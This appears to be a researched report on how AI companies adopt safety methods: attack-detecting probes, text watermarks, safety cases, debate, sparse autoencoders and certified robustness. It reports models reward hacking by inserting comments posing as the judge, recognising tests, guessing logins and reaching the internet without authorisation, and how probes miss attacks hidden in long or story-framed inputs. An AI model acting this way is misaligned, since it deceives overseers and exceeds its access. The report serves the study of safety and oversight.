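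Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, introduced the basic technique, linear probes, in 2016 to study what the layers of a neural network had learned. Kramár and colleagues found that simple probes failed on long inputs, which for Gemini can run to about a million tokens.

Suppose a ten-token request for an attack scores +5 per token, and the 99,990 tokens of harmless code around it score −1 each. The average is very close to −1, so a probe that averages over the whole input will classify the input as harmless. In the tests, such a probe missed 99% of attacks in long inputs.

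Kramár and colleagues instead averaged the scores within each stretch of ten tokens and took the highest average, which in this example is +5. Their chosen probe also learned which tokens to give more weight. It missed only 3% of the attacks in long inputs. Training a probe on long inputs gave a similar improvement but was 22 times more expensive.

Taking the highest score creates a different problem, because a long harmless document has many chances to contain a passage that looks suspicious. Kramár and colleagues also tested a moving-average probe that Anthropic researchers had proposed in 2025. It flagged 13.6% of long harmless inputs, compared with 1.2% for the chosen probe. Anthropic's publication therefore gave a rival company a method to test and improve.

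The table compares the chosen probe with a full language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) as the filter. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much.

| Type of attack | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short request | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Hidden in a long input | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Built up over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Disguised as a story by another AI | 42.5% | 20.7% |

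Combining the two methods gave a lower overall error than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. The probe handled the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini.

When Kramár and colleagues set the probe's threshold, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. This weighting makes sense because real attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a probe that flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests, as theirs did in one test, would raise about 70 false alarms for every real attack, and a company that blocked every flagged request would disrupt many programmers' legitimate work.

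Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini. However, the reported error rates come from test prompts, and they warn that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt.

### Watermarks for text

A text watermark lets people check whether a particular AI system wrote a passage. Google DeepMind's version, SynthID, slightly changes how the model picks words. A language model normally calculates a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random. SynthID draws several candidates, scores each one using a secret key, and chooses among them in a knockout tournament where the higher score wins. Readers can't see the pattern, but anyone with the key can recalculate the scores and check whether they are suspiciously high.

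In a simplified version, each possible word scores 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model always draws two different candidates. The winner scores 1 unless both candidates score 0, so it scores 1 three quarters of the time. A 200-word watermarked passage would have about 150 words that score 1, compared with about 100 in ordinary text. The count in ordinary text typically varies by only about 7 words either way, so the watermark would be obvious.

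The watermarking method fails when a question has only one sensible answer, because nearly all the candidates will be the same word and the tournament can't change the result. Translating a passage or rewriting it thoroughly also weakens the watermark.

Google announced on May 14 that it was bringing the method to its products, in Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024). The paper on the method appeared in *Nature* that October. By then, the researchers had compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses and found no meaningful difference in quality. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) quotes co-author Pushmeet Kohli as saying that a sophisticated method is "no use" if a company can't run it at the scale of modern AI.

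Google also released SynthID for other developers to use. But the tool identifies only text from systems that use it, so anyone can avoid the watermark by choosing a model without it. The user ratings suggest that the watermark didn't make Gemini noticeably worse, but they don't measure whether it has reduced deception.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already rely on safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about using them for the most advanced AI as still "nascent".

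A recent incident at OpenAI can illustrate how a safety case works. To argue that a model in training can't do harm outside its own computers, the company might claim that the model can't reach the internet, that a monitor will detect it if it does, and that staff can stop it in time.

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI model in training used a badly configured part of its network to send questions to an outside chatbot, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the work.

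The claim that the model couldn't reach the internet would therefore have been false. The monitor worked, but the slow response would have weakened the claim that staff could stop the model in time. OpenAI has since added two independent barriers to the internet, and a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A safety case would also need evidence that someone will give the order quickly.

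About a week after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. In November, OpenAI described a review that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. The review covers the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, the company can stop training or delay the release.

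These reviews apply the basic idea of a safety case, since the company has to show that a model is safe enough before it goes further. But a review can collect a lot of evidence without setting out a complete argument that others could check, so it's too early to say that OpenAI has adopted the full method.

### Did esteem come before use?

The table leaves out safety cases, since OpenAI is still developing them.

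| Method | Paper | Earliest use described here |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | June 2017 | By January 2021, trial version of OpenAI's language models |
| Training on written principles | December 2022 | March 2023, Claude |
| Filters for dangerous requests | January 2025 | May 2025, Claude Opus 4 |
| Probes for cyberattacks | January 2026 | By January 2026, Gemini |
| Text watermarks | October 2024 | By May 2024, Gemini |

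Training on human preferences was the only method that had years to attract other researchers' attention before companies used it in a major product. Other researchers had covered it in a survey by 2019 and built a benchmark around it before OpenAI made models trained this way its default in 2022. The other papers could have had few citations when companies adopted their methods, and the watermark was in use months before its paper appeared.

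As with the paper by Ouyang and colleagues, the watermark may be well regarded partly because it was put into use. Google tested it on 20 million responses from its own popular chatbot, which few academics could have done, and the experiment became part of a paper in *Nature*.

In most of these cases, the people who wrote the papers also worked closely with those who built the product. Cunningham and colleagues all work at Anthropic, and their paper credits some of them with monitoring classifiers on real traffic or building the infrastructure. Researchers also take methods with them when they change employers. Jan Leike was at DeepMind when he worked on the 2017 paper, at OpenAI when he worked on the one by Ouyang and colleagues, and at Anthropic when he advised the team behind the 2026 classifiers. Dario Amodei, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, now runs Anthropic.

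This looks like the advantage that biotechnology firms seemed to get from bridging scientists, but the evidence is weaker. Most of these papers came from the companies' own researchers, so their authors' links to the products are unsurprising. Linear probes are an exception, because they began at a university and two companies built safeguards on them without hiring the inventors.

The methods differ most in what they offer customers. Training on human preferences made models much more helpful, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to use it regardless of safety. Filters and probes don't improve answers to harmless questions, and they sometimes block those answers. They can still earn a company money by letting it sell a model that would otherwise be too dangerous to release, but the company will want them to be as cheap and unobtrusive as possible.

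These methods were designed with running costs and users in mind. Anthropic's newer classifiers cost about a thirtieth as much to run as the earlier design, Google put heavy weight on avoiding false alarms in its probes, and the watermark had to leave users' ratings unchanged. Other scientists might be just as impressed by a safeguard that caught twice as many attacks and doubled the cost of every answer, but a company would be much less likely to use it.

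## Why does some admired AI safety research go unused, and what else shapes practice?

Three well-cited lines of AI safety research have much less confirmed use than the filters and training methods companies have adopted. In *debate*, two AI systems argue in front of a judge. *Sparse autoencoders* break a model's internal activity into concepts that people can name. *Certified robustness* gives a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input won't change a system's answer. Each has met different obstacles, many of which researchers have reported openly.

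### AI safety via debate

Training on human preferences works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, and a person picks which one gets the reward. The researchers hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose.

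Suppose one debater claims that 1,024 numbers add up to 50,000, but the judge has time to check only one number. The debater has to split the list in half and state a total for each half. If the overall total is wrong, at least one half's total must be wrong, so the opponent picks that half and the debater splits it again. After ten splits they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check.

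The same idea extends to much harder problems. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that a judge with limited time could in principle check answers to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. But it argues that research on such methods should focus on learning. This is a fair criticism, because a proof that honesty wins when the debaters are perfect doesn't show that training will produce such debaters.

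A dishonest debater might also build an argument from 1,000 plausible steps when one is wrong and neither side can tell which. An opponent who must point to the error then has a one in 1,000 chance of finding it. Theorists call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes progress on it with newer rules, in which the opponent estimates how likely each step is to be true. Irving has said that most experiments since the original paper were too weak to detect the problem.

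Experiments with human judges have had modest success. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific topic, then choose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. But random guessing would be right half the time, so 57.6% is still a poor basis for training a model.

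Training takes far more judgments than people can easily provide, so companies would want AI judges. Debate had mixed results with these judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to about 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

Human judges are also open to manipulation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater's arguments exploited a common bias, and judges sided with that debater in 121 of 196 decisions. The eight judges who looked for inconsistencies sided with that debater only twice, but eight people are too few to show that looking for inconsistencies protects judges from manipulation.

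The best evidence for debate comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the solver trained alone, it learned to earn rewards without doing the task properly (*reward hacking*) by adding comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its answers included such comments.

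Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when a computer checked the answers. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

But without a word limit, the critic learned to write long critiques that persuaded the judge on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was wrong. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of up to 150 words, which can leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle error. Debate also took more training to reach its best performance.

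The experiment used maths because researchers can check the answers, but a company that can check the answers doesn't need debate. Kenton and colleagues don't report using the method in a released model, and no other company appears to have done so. Eight years after the original paper, it's unclear whether debate even counts as a method that a company has *tried* on a production model.

### Sparse autoencoders

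Few of a language model's activations correspond to a single concept. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the whole list of activations for a token, *h*, as a sum of *features*:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Here *b* is a fixed starting point, each *d* is a list of numbers that represents one feature, and each *z* is the strength of that feature. There may be millions of features, but training penalises the autoencoder for using many at once, so almost every *z* is zero for any one token. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and work out what the feature seems to mean.

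In 2024 Anthropic used this method to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. When its researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. Many researchers hoped to use the method to find features for deception or dangerous intent.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders before it compared them with linear probes, a simpler method that uses the activations directly. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested both on detecting harmful requests, including some disguised with jailbreaks that the detectors had not seen in training. The linear probes were almost perfect. Detectors based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. Those based on about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the probes on the new jailbreaks.

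Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder loses information needed for the task. The team gave research on improving sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool. Sparse autoencoders had helped the team find misleading patterns in its own training data, such as formatting that differed between harmful and harmless requests.

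Other tests have also been disappointing. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match the apparent advantages of autoencoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a model's activity well without finding the concepts behind it.

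Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and attributed many of the disagreements to differences in task and comparison method. In one test of controlling a model's response language, a simple method that directly edits the activations scored 84.5, and a version based on autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two versions edited different layers of the model, so the gap may not come entirely from the autoencoder.

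However, companies use sparse autoencoders to examine models. Anthropic experimented with their features in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also monitored samples of that model's training using features associated with deception and reward hacking.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer method whose output is easier to read. One copy of a model is trained to put an activation into words, and another to reconstruct the activation from those words. In a test of whether an investigator could find a model's hidden motive without seeing its training data, the method raised the success rate from under 3% to between 12 and 15%. Anthropic used it in safety audits of two models, but it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, which takes too much compute for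 large-scale monitoring.

### Certified robustness

Changes too small for people to see can make an image classifier mistake a photograph of a panda for one of a gibbon. Defences against such attacks often fail when attackers find a new method, so a guarantee that covers every small change is very attractive.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published one of the best-known methods, *randomized smoothing*, in 2019. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a vote. If the winning answer gets a share *p* of the votes, no change smaller than

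radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where σ is the amount of noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.25 and the winner gets 97.7% of the votes, the radius is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

This is a small change. Each test image had about 150,000 colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, so a change of size 0.5 spread evenly over them alters each by about 0.0013, a third of one brightness level on an ordinary screen. Even so, the system gave a correct and guaranteed answer for only 49% of images. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 67%, compared with about 76% for an ordinary network of the same kind, and each guarantee required 100,000 noisy copies of the image.

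Text is harder, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request. In 2023, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed a method that deletes parts of a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. If an attacker has added meaningless text to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions will be the original request. But the filter has to check 166,751 versions if the attacker can scatter up to three extra tokens anywhere in a 100-token prompt. The method also offers no guarantee if the attacker rephrases the request instead.

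None of the published methods traced earlier in OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards offers such a guarantee. Instead, the companies attack their own filters and count how often the filters fail. This proves much less, but it covers rephrasing, code words and any other trick the testers think of.

### Cost, usefulness and scale

The amount of computing a method needs seems to affect where a company uses it more than whether the company uses it at all. Anthropic began using classifiers even though the version in its first paper on them increased the computing needed to run a model by almost a quarter. A method that needs too much computing to run on every conversation may still be practical in an audit.

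Loss of usefulness to customers is a good explanation only for why certified robustness goes unused, since that method makes a model's ordinary answers worse. It is a weaker explanation for debate, which takes place during training, and for sparse autoencoders, which can read a model's activations without changing its answers.

Failure to work on large models is also a problem mainly for certified robustness. Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features in a large commercial model, so model size alone doesn't explain their limited use. The best-documented reason is that a simpler method did the same job better. The main obstacle for debate is a lack of evidence about how well it works on the tasks it was designed for.

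These obstacles don't stop a paper from being cited, and may even lead to more citations. Researchers who test a promising idea cite it whether or not it works, so negative results on sparse autoencoders also raise the original papers' citation counts and make them look more admired.

### What do safety benchmarks measure?

A company might also ignore a method because the evidence for it comes from a poor test. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined models' scores on general tests into one measure of capability and compared it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety scores rose with capability, including those on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company can therefore report progress on such a benchmark just by releasing a more capable model.

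Suppose a new training method raises the safety score of a company's current model from 60 to 65, but the company's next model will score 70 without the method. Other researchers may cite the method, but the company has little reason to use it unless it also improves the next model.

Newer tests avoid some of this problem. MASK first establishes what a model treats as true, then pressures it to contradict that. Its developers found in 2025 that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Safety scores also don't always improve with each release. In about 4,100 simulated sessions, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5, but better than Mythos 5.

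Test scores can also mislead because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, as Mythos 5.2 seemed to. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders found signs of such recognition on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark and in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions, but in under 1% of real conversations. These figures are uncertain because the autoencoders' output sometimes includes false details.

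### Practices that began with incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which a mistake in an outside company's test environment let Claude models reach the internet. It also describes a case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

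Anthropic responded quickly, pausing outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly pausing its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A similar incident had occurred at OpenAI earlier that summer, and Fortune (2026) reports that both companies asked METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, to investigate. OpenAI cut off live internet access for its frontier training after a separate incident in September, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding more unintended actions on real websites.

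Engineers already knew how to isolate a computer system, and the companies didn't need an influential paper to see that a model without internet access can't break into a website. The incidents made isolation seem worth the inconvenience. Training on human preferences took more than three years to get from a paper to a trial product, while these restrictions took weeks or months.

Companies also change their practices when they find problems in their own training. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed that some tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password and rewarded it for getting in anyway. In a later test with the same kind of screen, every Claude model in use tried to guess the login every time. Anthropic then audited all its training tasks of this type, found that about half either encouraged cheating or made it easy, and temporarily removed them from future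 training.

Anthropic had checked these tasks before using them, but with older models that weren't capable enough to find the loopholes. Research still mattered, because papers had described reward hacking years earlier and the company was looking for it. But Anthropic couldn't have learned from those papers which of its tasks were faulty.

### Practices that the law requires

METR proposed in 2023 that AI companies publish policies saying which dangerous abilities they would test for and what they would do if a model had them. A company piloted the first such policy that September, and sixteen companies promised in May 2024 to publish their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that existed by the end of 2025. All twelve include safeguards for models in use, eight say when the company would stop developing a model, and seven commit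 the company to testing designed to bring out a model's full abilities.

Governments have since made parts of this practice mandatory. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that follow it must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

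These rules cover what a company must assess and disclose in much more detail than which method it must use. A company could comply with both without using debate or sparse autoencoders. SB 53 might discourage companies from promising to use unproven methods, because a company must use any method it writes into its framework.

METR compared what the policies say but didn't check whether companies follow them. Most of the policies came before the laws, so we can't credit the laws with everything in the policies. The laws' clearest effect is that a large developer can no longer simply drop its policy.

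### Research that companies keep private

Some useful safety research may look unused, or be missing from the record, because a company delayed or withheld the paper. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects what is known about this, mainly from press reports and current and former employees. The best-documented policy is Google DeepMind's. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and required authors to convince several staff members before publishing.

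Accounts differ on how openly OpenAI publishes its safety research. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in 2025 that the company doesn't publish most of its safety work. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that it does publish most of its research on the most extreme risks. Steven Adler, another former employee, described resistance to publishing research that draws attention to those risks. A senior Anthropic researcher said that staff there are generally free to publish, but that teams often weigh the usefulness of the research against the effort of publishing it.

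Lack of time probably explains much of the unpublished work, and some results would help attackers or rivals if published. A company may also have a reason to hide a safety method that works but costs too much, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the company doesn't use it. There is no direct evidence that this has happened, but in a 2025 study of self-driving cars, people in the industry said companies treat safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

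A six-month publication delay is long compared with how quickly companies adopt methods. Anthropic deployed its first classifiers four months after publishing the paper on them. If it had delayed that paper by six months, the method would have been in use before other researchers could read about it or cite it.

### Can unused research still be valuable?

Research can improve a company's decisions even if no product contains the method. After finding that linear probes worked better than sparse autoencoders, Smith and colleagues suggested using probes to monitor models with little compute. Google DeepMind published its work on probes for Gemini less than a year later, and János Kramár co-wrote both studies. Joshua Engels, who co-wrote the 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues, also worked on the Gemini probes. Their research on sparse autoencoders had given them experience with probes,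 the simpler method that Google later used.

A method can also be useful to a different company. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that probes based on sparse autoencoders detect personal information for Rakuten's AI agents. In its tests, these probes carried over from artificial training data to real data much better than other probes, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues found for harmful requests. Goodfire sells this kind of technology, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Still, sparse autoencoders may suit some tasks better than others.

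Governments can learn from research that companies don't use. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what a developer would have to prove before relying on debate, including that it had solved the obfuscated arguments problem and had good human judgments to learn from. The institute built part of its research programme around the gaps in this safety case. A regulator could also use the list to question a company that claimed to have made debate work, though we don't yet know of one that has.

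It may also be too early to judge. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argues that future sparse autoencoders might be useful even if current ones are not. Debate is meant for models whose work people can't check, so its main use may come later. In biomedicine, the typical paper's yearly citations from patents peaked after eight years, so eight years isn't unusually long by that standard.

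But supporters could say this about any unused method, so they should also say what they expect to happen and when. Kenton and colleagues say the next step for debate is to test it on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. If debate also reduces reward hacking on those tasks, companies will have a much better reason to use it.
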